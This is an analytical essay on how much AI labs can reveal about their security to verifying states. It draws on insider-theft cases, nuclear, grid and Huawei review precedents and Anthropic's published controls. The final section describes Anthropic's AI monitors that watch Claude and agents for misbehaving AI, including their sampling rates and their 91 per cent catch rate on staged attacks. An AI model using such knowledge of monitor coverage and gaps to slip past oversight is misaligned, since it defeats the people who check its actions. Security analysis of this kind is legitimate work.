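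Gaps in monitoring are the most dangerous thing to reveal. Suppose there are ten ways to steal the weights and the lab watches for nine. A thief who knows only that the lab covers 90 per cent of methods has a one-in-ten chance of picking the unwatched one, but if he knows which one it is, he can use it.

If a lab tells an inspector everything it watches, it also reveals what it doesn't watch, because anyone who knows how data centres work can list the usual methods and cross off the ones the lab mentioned. The lab can safely describe its coverage only in general terms or in part, and then the inspector can't tell whether something missing from the description is a blind spot.

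Employees learn what is watched, and by whom, without stealing any documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, for taking thousands of pages about AI technology for China's benefit (Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors alleged in the original indictment that Ding spent months working in China for another company while a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. If so, he knew that the door system recorded badges and not faces. But he did not evade Google's network monitoring, and the company became suspicious when he sent a batch of files to a personal account from China.

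### Warning attackers about decoys

Many of RAND's experts doubted the value of decoys, the fake machines and files also called honeypots. The Tularosa study, an experiment by the computer scientist Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, gives some reason to think decoys are useful.

More than 130 professional red-teamers, whose job is to break into clients' networks with permission, each attacked a simulated network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the participants that there might be deception. This produced four groups:

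| | Not told about deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| **No decoys** | Control group | Warning only |
| **Decoys** | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, compared how far different groups of participants got. Those who faced decoys and had been warned that some machines might be fake fell furthest behind the control group. The warning meant they could look for traps, but they didn't know which machines were fake, so they had reason to distrust the real ones too.

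A lab could therefore tell a verifying state that it uses decoys and perhaps lose nothing, or even gain. A bluff would not bring the same benefit, because the warning had less effect on participants whose network contained no decoys. The experiment is no evidence that a lab could safely reveal more, because no participant received a list of the decoys. An intruder with such a list would avoid them.

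Real spies also differ from the participants in ways that could change the result. The exercise lasted days, while a state can spend months watching a network and may notice that some machines are never used. A spy with a friend on the staff could ask which servers were real. The participants had good reason to believe a warning from the people running the experiment, whereas a rival might dismiss a lab's announcement as a bluff. The participants also had nothing to fear from getting caught, so a spy inside the building might take the warning more seriously than they did, though a hacker safe in another country might not.

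### The LastPass engineer

In 2022, a thief stole from the password company LastPass by attacking one of its engineers. RAND used the breach as an example of the harm an old, unpatched flaw can do, but LastPass's account also shows how the thief used information from one intrusion to prepare another.

In August 2022 an attacker broke into a LastPass software engineer's work laptop and used it to reach the company's software development system. Over four days he took source code, technical information and some internal credentials, but no customer data. LastPass declared the incident closed. It later discovered that he had used what he stole to "identify targets" for a second attack.

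The thief now wanted LastPass's backups, which the company kept encrypted in cloud storage. Only four engineers had access to the decryption keys. The thief broke into the home computer of one of them through a flaw in a media program and installed software that recorded what the engineer typed. After the engineer passed the extra login check, the thief captured the master password and opened the engineer's company password vault, which contained the keys. He then copied backups that included customers' encrypted passwords, and was active in the cloud storage until late October.

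LastPass had logging and alarms switched on throughout. But the thief was using a real engineer's credentials, so his activity looked much like the engineer's ordinary work. LastPass says an alarm revealed him when he tried to do something the account had no permission to do. He had avoided detection for weeks because he knew whom to impersonate, even though he had no list of the monitoring's blind spots.

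This is stronger evidence than the manuals stolen from OPM, because LastPass itself linked the stolen information to the later attack. But it did not say what that information was. The "targets" may have been people, systems or both, and the thief also used data from another company's breach. He may have learned the engineer's name from documents, from records of who had changed the code, or from a public profile.

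RAND's advice to give few people access to the weights is still sound after the LastPass case, as long as outsiders can't find out who those people are. Having only four keyholders made each one a valuable target, but if LastPass had given the keys to 400 engineers, the thief could have chosen whichever of 400 home computers was easiest to break into.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations, and no court has yet decided whether he planted the device. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though his lawyers plan to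 ask for a delay.

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to the criminal complaint as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on about six occasions in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI put a camera in the room after finding the recorder, and the FBI alleges that it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. If that is right, the new camera worked because he didn't know about it.

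OpenAI believes the device had been there for only about two days when its staff found it, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). But prosecutors have since claimed that Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, as reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If the prosecutors are right, the company missed several weeks of recording.

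Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal tool to search for building addresses, the capacities of conference rooms, meeting calendars and the places where executives met outside partners (Anews' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026)). In a later court filing, they added that he had searched for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and for which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers (Reuters, carried by The Indian Express). The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, mentions searches about a 9 September visit by Saudi officials to OpenAI's offices.

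Most companies treat room calendars, seating capacities and executives' travel plans as routine information. An employee needs to know which room holds twelve people and when it is free. But a spy could combine the calendar with the seating capacities to work out which room to bug and on which day. Someone who knew an executive's travel plans would know when to approach her abroad, or when her laptop would be in a hotel room.

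Nobody has shown that Alfozan did anything of the kind for a foreign state. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with interception, not with economic espionage or the theft of trade secrets (Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). But they have also suggested that he may have wanted the recordings for his own business prospects. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government and portray him as an overly curious tinkerer.

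In November the prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at a hearing on 24 November, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026)).

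If the account of the searches is accurate, the case suggests that an engineer with no part in those meetings could look up a good deal about who would attend them, and that other people could have done the same. It is not evidence that staff information helped a foreign intelligence service. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some employees had long worried about how widely information was available inside the company. OpenAI replied that it now restricts access to sensitive work and conducts regular security reviews of its internal tools.

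Hackers working remotely can also get in through staff. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the one that stores much of its code. The researchers told OpenAI what they had found, and the company thanked them, but a hostile team could have kept quiet.

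### Why names are hard to replace

If a lab replaced the 20 people who can copy the weights, a spy could still approach those 20, and the lab might struggle to find 20 more engineers who can do the work and pass the vetting. The people themselves can't change much about their lives either. The federal employees whose background files were stolen from OPM could change their passwords, but not their debts, illnesses or relatives abroad.

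A foreign service that has the names can recruit people without blackmail. It can offer someone a better job, which is legal in most places, and then ask about the old one. It can also look for people who already sympathise with it. In 2022 a jury found a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify the government's critics on the platform. Changing every password at Twitter would not have made him less useful to those officials, because the company would have given him the new ones while he worked there.

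The advantage of knowing who can copy the weights is easy to estimate. Suppose 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees can, and a spy can approach five employees before one reports him. If he chooses at random, he has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If he can narrow the search to a group of 100 that includes all 20, his chance rises to 68 per cent. If he has a list of their names, all five people he approaches will be able to copy the weights.

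Spies choose their targets deliberately. AI researchers put their names on papers, and many employees describe their jobs on public profiles. Reuters notes that labs keep a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff. A lab can't hide who works for it, but it can hide which permissions each employee has.

A lab can also make each name less useful to an attacker by requiring two people to approve every copy. Suppose a foreign service could approach all 20 people without anyone reporting it, and each had a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to help. The service would have a 64 per cent chance of recruiting at least one person but only a 26 per cent chance of recruiting two or more. That is still too high for a lab to publish the list. The rule helps more if the people who refuse also report the approach.

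### What a lab can reveal about its staff

A verifying state doesn't need names to judge whether a lab limits access properly. If a lab says that 20 people can copy the weights, an inspector can compare that number with RAND's limit for SL3, while a thief still doesn't know who the 20 people are. Such figures would also help settle some arguments. The people who spoke to Reuters said that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the details of many sensitive projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the weights are not in the main store. If OpenAI stated how many employees could open each store, an outsider could judge how serious the problem was.

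The lab can publish its vetting rules too. The US government publishes its guidelines for deciding who may hold a security clearance, and a candidate who reads that large unexplained debts count against him still has to explain his debts. But the lab should keep the results of the vetting secret, because a foreign intelligence service that learned which engineers had money troubles would know whom to bribe.

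Disclosing the size of the security team is nearly harmless. A week has 168 hours, so a lab needs just over four people working 40 hours each to keep one seat filled day and night. A team of 24, RAND's minimum for SL3, can keep at most five people on duty around the clock. But a thief can't tell from the team's size whether the lab spreads them evenly or leaves one analyst alone at three on a Sunday morning. He could learn that from the duty roster, and the guard in the two-storeroom game showed how much that would help him.

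Changes in headcount can also be informative. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. An outsider could infer from this that the company was serious about security, or that a lot needed fixing, but a thief couldn't tell from either where to start.

These figures become harmful when they describe small groups. A lab can safely say that 20 of its 1,000 employees can copy the weights. If it adds that all 20 belong to a storage team of 25, a spy can look for the team's members on a professional networking site and approach them, knowing that four in five can copy the weights. The lab should therefore check each new figure against those it has already released, because together they may identify people whom no single figure would.

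An inspector who visits the lab may learn staff names without asking. She sees who opens the doors and who answers technical questions, and she may overhear who is unhappy with their pay. The lab can limit this by choosing whom she meets. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, is already publicly known, so introducing him would reveal nothing new. The engineers who can copy the weights could work in another building during her visit.

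## Where have nuclear, power-grid and telecoms reviewers drawn the line?

Nuclear plants, power companies and makers of telephone equipment have shown their defences to outsiders for years, in a few cases to outsiders from other countries. Regulators have written rules about which details may leave the site.

### What American nuclear plants must hide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has a category called Safeguards Information for unclassified details that would help a thief or saboteur. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists the protected details by kind.

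A plant must keep secret its lock combinations and passwords, its guards' patrol routes and schedules, the position and wiring of its alarms, and any drawing or map that shows the final design of its security system. It must also keep secret the lists of vital equipment in its security plans, because a saboteur would start with them. Drawings and alarm layouts are exempt if the public can easily see what they show, so a plant can disclose that it has a fence but can't publish a plan of the sensors along it. Swire draws a similar distinction between a high wall and a hidden camera.

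The NRC also protects the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. A gang planning to storm a reactor needs to know how many armed guards it must overpower, and a lab could hide the number of guards at its data centre for the same reason. It could still publish the number of analysts in its security team, because a hacker doesn't have to outnumber them.

The NRC publishes a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, but the "adversary characteristics document" that goes with it is also protected. A saboteur who knew exactly what a plant had prepared for could bring slightly more. RAND and the SL5 Task Force publish their descriptions of attackers, but these are too rough to help much in planning a theft.

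The NRC keeps secret the parts of an inspection report that reveal an uncorrected defect. Once the plant has corrected the defect, the NRC may release the information, but it must first consider how disclosure would affect other plants with similar security systems. The same concern applies to AI labs that describe their flaws after repairing them. If two labs use the same storage software, the first lab's account of a repaired flaw might help someone rob the second.

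Some information loses its protection with time. Schedules for shipments of nuclear material stop being Safeguards Information 10 days after the last shipment in a series. The 10 days start after the last shipment because, if a company sends a truck down the same road every second Tuesday, publishing the first trip would reveal the rest.

Anyone who wants to see Safeguards Information normally needs a work-related reason, an FBI criminal records check and a further background check. Holders must lock the documents in a container that doesn't identify its contents. If they post them, they have to use two envelopes and leave the outer one unmarked. These rules would be hard to apply to a foreign inspector, since an FBI check might find little about someone who has always lived abroad.

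### Harmless facts that add up

A released document can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is harmless on its own. The NRC's rule directs officials to take care that a document they release cannot "be combined with other unprotected information" to reveal something protected.

Suppose a plant has a 300-metre fence beside a river. A photograph in a local newspaper shows that the fence has only two cameras. The manufacturer's brochure lists the model's range as 50 metres in each direction. The regulator's public report on an old, corrected defect mentions that the plant relies on cameras alone along the river. Two cameras can cover at most 200 metres, so a reader with all three documents knows that at least 100 metres of the fence is unwatched.

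The rule gives no method for finding such combinations, but it does limit who may release a document. Either the NRC must make or approve the decision, or whoever makes it must consult the person or organisation that originally protected the document. Someone involved may therefore remember what is already public, but they can't know what a supplier will put in next year's brochure, and they can't undo the publication of the newspaper photograph.

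The work of checking combinations also grows quickly. Twenty published facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No official will check them all by hand. An AI model could search them for useful combinations, but a thief could use one to do the same. A lab that releases a little more each year, as AI disclosure laws may require, would have to repeat the search every time.

### The utilities without names

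American power companies had a dispute about publishing a utility's name together with an account of its cybersecurity violations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the high-voltage grid and relies on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, to enforce the cybersecurity rules. When a utility breaks a rule, NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty that names the utility and describes what went wrong. For about ten years from 2010, the public could read an edited account without the name.

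The arrangement came under pressure when journalists began naming the utilities. In January 2019 NERC reported that an unidentified utility had agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, the largest such penalty on record. *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that the press had identified the company as Duke Energy. Reporters also named DTE Energy and the Californian utility PG&E, according to Rosen (2019), who writes for Public Citizen. Meanwhile, FERC was getting an unprecedented number of freedom of information requests.

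In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC published a white paper that proposed reversing the arrangement. Each notice would have a public cover letter with the utility's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty (FERC, 2019). Nonpublic attachments would describe the nature of the violation, the repairs and any remaining weaknesses.

The industry objected that an attacker could use the cover letter to find a company's problem areas. This is plausible because each standard covers a particular subject, so the letter would show roughly where the utility had been weak. The Department of Energy (2019) said it generally supported the new format, though it called combining protection with transparency "worthy but challenging".

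A few months earlier, in the Duke case, the trade associations had also warned that utilities "may re-evaluate whether they will continue to self-report" if FERC released their names. Public Citizen (2019) quoted this warning in its comments on the white paper and called it an implied promise to break the law, since self-reporting is compulsory. It also quoted a FERC official, David Ortiz, who had said that utilities seldom reported successful cyberattacks even when they were assured of confidentiality. If he was right, confidentiality hadn't made utilities much more candid about attacks. But the associations were talking about rule violations, which utilities may be more willing to admit.

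On 23 September 2020 FERC and NERC reversed their position in a second white paper, which concluded that the first proposal was "insufficient to protect the security of the bulk power system". According to S&P Global's *Citing security risks, FERC, NERC to keep cyber violation details under wraps* (2020), FERC would now keep each filing entirely confidential, and NERC would stop posting even the edited accounts. Before the review, those accounts had let the public see what had happened but not who was responsible.

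Daniel Skees, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, welcomed the new policy but told S&P Global that the industry would lose the edited notices, which utilities had used to learn what had gone wrong at other companies and how those companies had fixed it. FERC's staff still publish general lessons from their own audits, including a report on the 2026 audits. This preserves some of the benefit without describing individual companies.

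### Did secrecy protect the grid or its worst companies?

The Foundation for Resilient Societies, a campaigning group, made the fullest case against secrecy in its *Comments submitted to FERC on October 28, 2019* (2019). It counted 6,317 violations of grid standards in NERC's records between July 2010 and September 2019. NERC had concealed the utility's name in 3,892 of them, or 62 per cent.

In 273 of those cases, the utility had broken a rule unrelated to cybersecurity. The Foundation for Resilient Societies explained that some utilities had settled both kinds of violation in one notice. The cybersecurity violations made the whole notice anonymous, which also hid who had committed the other violations, such as failing to trim trees near power lines. The practice stopped in 2017. A lab could similarly put a fact that is embarrassing but harmless to disclose in the same document as its network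 diagram, so a verifying state should ask for the two separately.

PG&E was the foundation's main example of a poor performer protected by secrecy. The company paid $98,500 in 2014, $1.125 million in 2016 and $2.7 million in 2018 for violating cybersecurity and other standards. NERC left the company's name out of its public notices each time, so investors and state regulators couldn't see from them that one company kept breaking the rules and paying larger penalties.

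But the same history gives some reason to doubt that publicity would have helped. In 2009, when the notices still named companies, PG&E paid $100,000 for violations, including in its tree-trimming programme, and it still broke other rules later. The foundation also linked secrecy to California's wildfires and blackouts, but it admitted it did not know whether PG&E had broken the tree-trimming rule again in the following ten years.

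The foundation had a stronger case when it tested whether FERC would ever release an old name. In April 2019 it asked which utilities had committed the violations in two public notices. The utilities had fixed all the cybersecurity problems by February 2009. FERC listed the factors it considers, such as whether the repairs are complete, how long ago the notice appeared, and whether the violation was technical or administrative. It then refused, saying the names "in combination with" the notices could make the utilities a target.

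These factors are sensible and resemble the NRC's, but the decision is harder to defend. A ten-year-old repaired flaw could still matter if the utility had kept the same equipment, as OPM had with its mainframe, but the part of the letter the foundation quotes gives no such reason. The foundation suspected that FERC had pasted in a standard refusal. If a regulator refuses to name anyone even after ten years, the public can't tell whether a refusal protects the grid or spares a company embarrassment.

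Thomas Popik, who chaired the foundation, argued after the 2020 decision that foreign adversaries already knew the grid's weaknesses, so only Americans would remain unaware of them. He offered no evidence for this in his statement, and an adversary who knows some weaknesses may still benefit from learning about others. He argued more convincingly that utilities need state commissions to approve spending on security, and that commissions are unlikely to approve much if they don't know which companies have a problem.

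Michael Mabee, the private citizen whose requests had helped expose PG&E, sued FERC to obtain more names. In its *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), FERC asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. Mabee asked for the opposite. *Plaintiff's Notice of Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025) shows that he was still submitting evidence in January 2025.

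The news reports about Duke, DTE and PG&E were a small, accidental test of whether publicly naming companies leads to attacks on them. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked these three because of the reports. But three companies are too few to settle the question, and an attacker wouldn't have said publicly that the reports gave him the idea.

NERC's old anonymous notices wouldn't work for AI labs. NERC could hide one utility among many, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a regulator reported that an unnamed lab had left a server unpatched in its new data centre in Texas, most readers who follow the industry would know which lab it was. The regulator would do better to pool its findings on all the labs into one annual report, as FERC's staff do with their audits.

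### Reviewers by invitation

The NRC and FERC are domestic regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sends foreigners to review a country's nuclear security. It created this service, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), in 1995.

A mission starts with a request from the government. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a booklet of lessons from 100 missions, lists five modules the government can choose from: its national security system, a nuclear facility, transport, radioactive material and computer security. The visitors compare what they find with treaties and IAEA guidance. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) leave responsibility for protecting the material with the state, so the mission can advise but cannot order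 repairs.

The teams are small and international. Nuclear Engineering International reported on a seven-person mission to Zimbabwe, with a leader from Côte d'Ivoire, one IAEA employee, and experts from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia. The team met officials from the radiation authority, the president's office and several ministries.

Reviewers see more sensitive places on missions to countries with larger nuclear programmes. In the United States, nine people spent 11 days reviewing the country's laws, its regulator and the physical protection of a facility, and visited a research reactor site at Sandia, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A two-week mission to Belarus covered the country's first nuclear power station, the transport of nuclear material and computer security in nuclear facilities, according to the same publication.

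The host country controls what happens to the findings. The IAEA (2016) says in a leaflet that it treats mission reports as "Highly Confidential" and shares each one only with the country concerned. Since 2016 it has kept a database of good practices, which it shares with other countries if the host agrees. The database has become a large collection of things that countries do well, but their failures stay in the confidential reports.

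This confidentiality gives governments a good reason to let the experts in, but it makes IPPAS nearly useless for verification. Belarus's neighbours know that a mission visited the power station, but the IAEA won't tell them what it found. They can infer only that the government was willing to be examined by people it had invited. Presumably Belarus could show them the report, but a government is more likely to share a favourable one.

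Experts can also reveal what they saw even if their report is confidential. The Zimbabwe team included people from six foreign countries, any of whom could have told their own governments about a badly guarded store. IAEA (2025), a draft guide to protecting nuclear security information, traces the need for confidentiality to an amendment to the main treaty on physical protection and to a convention on nuclear terrorism. But these treaties don't make it much easier to catch an expert who reveals something.

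### American visits to foreign reactors

The United States has a stronger reason to inspect other countries' nuclear security because it supplied some of the material. It has exported highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, for research reactors and other civilian purposes, and it depends on the recipients to guard that uranium.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how well American officials could check this and found that the export agreements gave them no specific right to inspect security. Teams from three American agencies visited when the host country permitted it, but GAO concluded that they had not systematically visited the countries with the most dangerous material. The teams made 55 visits from 1994 through 2010, or just over three a year worldwide, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials'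 *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas* (2011).

In 2015 GAO reported that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites for more than 20 years, although the sites together held over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. According to Exchange Monitor, the Department of Energy blamed technical concerns and "political challenges, including access to key sites". A later note on the web page for GAO (2011) records that teams have since visited all the sites with the most sensitive quantities "to the extent practicable given access concerns". That wording leaves open the possibility that a site's owner still refuses access.

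GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring inspection rights by law if negotiators couldn't get them into future agreements. The best time to ask for access is before delivery, when the other country still wants something. A government that exports AI chips could write security visits into the terms of sale. Once the chips are running in someone else's data centre, that government will have to rely on goodwill, as the Americans did with their uranium.

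GAO has also had to decide how much of its own findings to publish. It gave Congress a classified report on the overseas material in June 2011 and released an unclassified version in September. An earlier GAO report covered visits to five foreign research reactors whose security the United States had helped improve. Four fell short of IAEA guidelines in some way. At two, the guards had never practised emergency responses with outside forces, and at one the staff did not search visitors before letting them into areas with nuclear material.

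The public summary describes these weaknesses without saying which reactor had which. A thief who read it would still have to find the reactor that didn't search people. Anyone who had visited that reactor already knew, so withholding its name achieved little. The missing emergency exercises are different, because a visitor couldn't tell that they hadn't been held.

### Huawei's code in Banbury

Britain has the closest precedent for a state examining a company from a rival country. The Chinese firm Huawei sold equipment to British telephone companies, and the government worried about what might be in it. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government.

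Huawei owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, and the centre's staff were Huawei employees with British security clearances. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board that supervised them, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, so Huawei was letting people who answered to a foreign spy agency look for flaws in its products.

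The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". But by March 2019 it was reporting "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence", though it did not think the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019).

The centre had been open for more than eight years by then. Huawei's products may have got worse, or the centre's staff may have learned where to look. Either way, a foreign inspector is unlikely to learn in one week at an AI lab whether its engineers are careless.

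According to Converge Digest, the 2020 report disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's improvement plans. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reported that a year later the board found "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years.

Some repairs followed publication, though fewer than the board wanted. It is hard to say how much the publicity had to do with them. Huawei owned the centre and could learn about the defects privately, so the public reports added only pressure and embarrassment, which apparently weren't enough to secure the remaining repairs.

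No publicly known attack started from one of these reports. A hacker who reads that a company writes poor software learns that its products are worth searching for flaws, but still has to find one. The clearest harm was to Huawei's reputation. Skadden, an American law firm, thought the 2019 report supported concerns US officials had already raised about the company. An AI lab in the same position might expect a critical report to be more likely to frighten its customers than to help a thief.

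The reports then stopped appearing. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph claim that Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, had decided to shelve publication. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says the centre's work continued, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the annual report. The government department did not comment, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had a security reason for not publishing.

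### Who saw what

| Case | What reviewers saw | What the public could read | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Layouts, alarms, guard plans and open defects | The rule, and some defects after repair | No known attack from a release under the rule |
| US power companies | Violations, repairs and remaining weaknesses | Edited accounts until 2020, then general lessons | Repeat offenders stayed anonymous until the press named them |
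| IPPAS missions | Laws, site protection and sometimes computer security | Good practices, if the host agreed | Hosts got advice, but other states got no proof |
| US visits abroad | Physical security at sites that let them in | Kinds of weakness, without site names | Some important sites went unvisited for over 20 years |
| Huawei's centre | The company's software and equipment | General verdicts on its defects | Partial repairs and more distrust of Huawei |

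In all five cases, the reviewers saw much more than the public did. The known harms came mostly from secrecy or refused access, but harms from disclosure are harder to count. Journalists and auditors can count missing visits and anonymous violations but not the thefts that secrecy prevented, and a spy who uses a leaked report has no reason to say so. Even a friendly reviewer's files can leak. Hackers have broken into the US government's chemical-security database, for example.

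Most of these reviewers were also domestic, invited or at least on good terms with the people they reviewed. The British review of Huawei is a partial exception, though Huawei had reason to cooperate because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. The British had reason to tell Huawei about flaws instead of keeping them for later use, since their own telephone networks ran on the equipment. They also examined the products Huawei was selling, not the network where it kept its secrets. A state verifying an AI lab would ask about the lab's equivalent of that network, and it might never use the lab's products.

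The American visits to foreign reactors more closely match the motives of a state verifying an AI agreement. The Americans wanted the reactors to be well guarded because a theft from one could threaten the United States. A state that signs an AI agreement would likewise want its rival's weights to be safe from criminals and other governments. But the United States had plenty of uranium of its own, so its hosts had little reason to fear that the visitors were planning to steal theirs.

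## What do AI labs already disclose about their security, and to whom?

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it added to the log a list of 17 kinds of protection that it planned for its more capable models. Many are routine at any careful company, such as scanning outside software for known flaws. Others give a thief some idea of what to expect. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait, restrict laptops missing critical updates, and sweep its offices for listening devices.

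Anthropic said it kept the list general to give outsiders some insight "without compromising our defenses against potential threats", and that it hoped other organisations would learn from the list. In Swire's terms, Anthropic applied the open source model to its principles and the military model to its details.

### Four controls out of a hundred

Anthropic disclosed more when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company added more than 100 security controls, and it describes four at some length. Anyone who needs the model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Employees' computers run only approved programs. Engineers must sign their changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers.

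The fourth control is a cap on outgoing data. Anthropic called its cap "preliminary" and gave no figure for it. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, which suggests they weren't low enough yet. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described the weights as "multi-terabyte", so a thief trying to estimate how long the copying would take would know the rough size of the files but not the speed.

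Anthropic also disclosed that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", just above its own 5 per cent minimum. The figure is nearly useless to a thief, but an outsider can't judge it without knowing which jobs count as adjacent. If a fifth of those people did only adjacent work, about 4.2 per cent of employees would be doing security itself.

The most informative part of the 2025 document may be its list of attackers that Anthropic did not claim to stop. Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), excludes states that target the company specifically. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which means insiders, whatever their skill, who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND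 expects a lab at SL3 to stop disloyal employees, so an inspector who took ASL-3 to mean SL3 would overestimate the protection against them.

Anthropic repeated these exclusions in Appendix 6.4 of its second Risk Report, in August 2026, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. This account comes from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading of the 186-page report. A verifying state learns more from that admission than from a list of controls, because it shows whether the lab claims to be at SL4. The admission might encourage a foreign intelligence service, but the service would still have to find a way in.

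### Six hidden caveats

Anthropic's February report named ten controls on the weights and described each in a sentence or two. For example, holders of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the company's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the credentials are valid.

Anthropic removed one entire appendix, including its title, and cut part of its entry on two-person approval. It gave "public safety considerations" as the reason in both places, while elsewhere in the report it cited the protection of intellectual property. Such labels help outsiders tell whether a lab is hiding something from thieves or from competitors. But the lab chooses the labels, and readers can't check them without seeing the missing text.

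In August Anthropic listed the same ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, the lab redacted caveats on six of them without showing which six. This tells a thief little about where to start, but it still lets an inspector see that more than half of the lab's main controls have caveats it considers too sensitive to publish, although some of these may be minor.

A reader who compares the two reports can narrow the possibilities slightly. In February, Anthropic put its redaction footnote on the entry for two-person approval, so that control is probably one of the six. If it is, 126 combinations remain. The reader can make this guess from just two documents, both of which Anthropic had already edited for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns its officials about what readers can learn by combining documents in this way.

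The August report may also have made Anthropic a more attractive target. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models and which it did not plan to release. Nobody outside the company can pay to use this model, so a rival that wants it has to steal it or build its own. Anthropic wrote that theft becomes more attractive as it closes the other ways of copying what its models can do. But a government needs to know that a model exists before it can ask how the lab protects it.

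### How often the monitors look

Anthropic uses AI models to check what its employees and their AI agents do with Claude. These checks are mainly meant to find misbehaving AI, and the company has separate systems for catching hackers. But both might detect an intruder who took over an employee's account and used Claude to explore the network.

In February, Anthropic reported that for more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI monitor examined at least a tenth of the code edits Claude made and the commands it issued in its programming tool. The monitor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. In a test, the monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 staged attacks. An intruder who reads this learns that the monitor would miss about one such attack in eleven, but not which kinds.

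The August figures are more detailed, with a separate sampling rate for each type of traffic. These rates vary widely. The table shows the probability that a monitor choosing actions at random would examine at least one of an intruder's actions.

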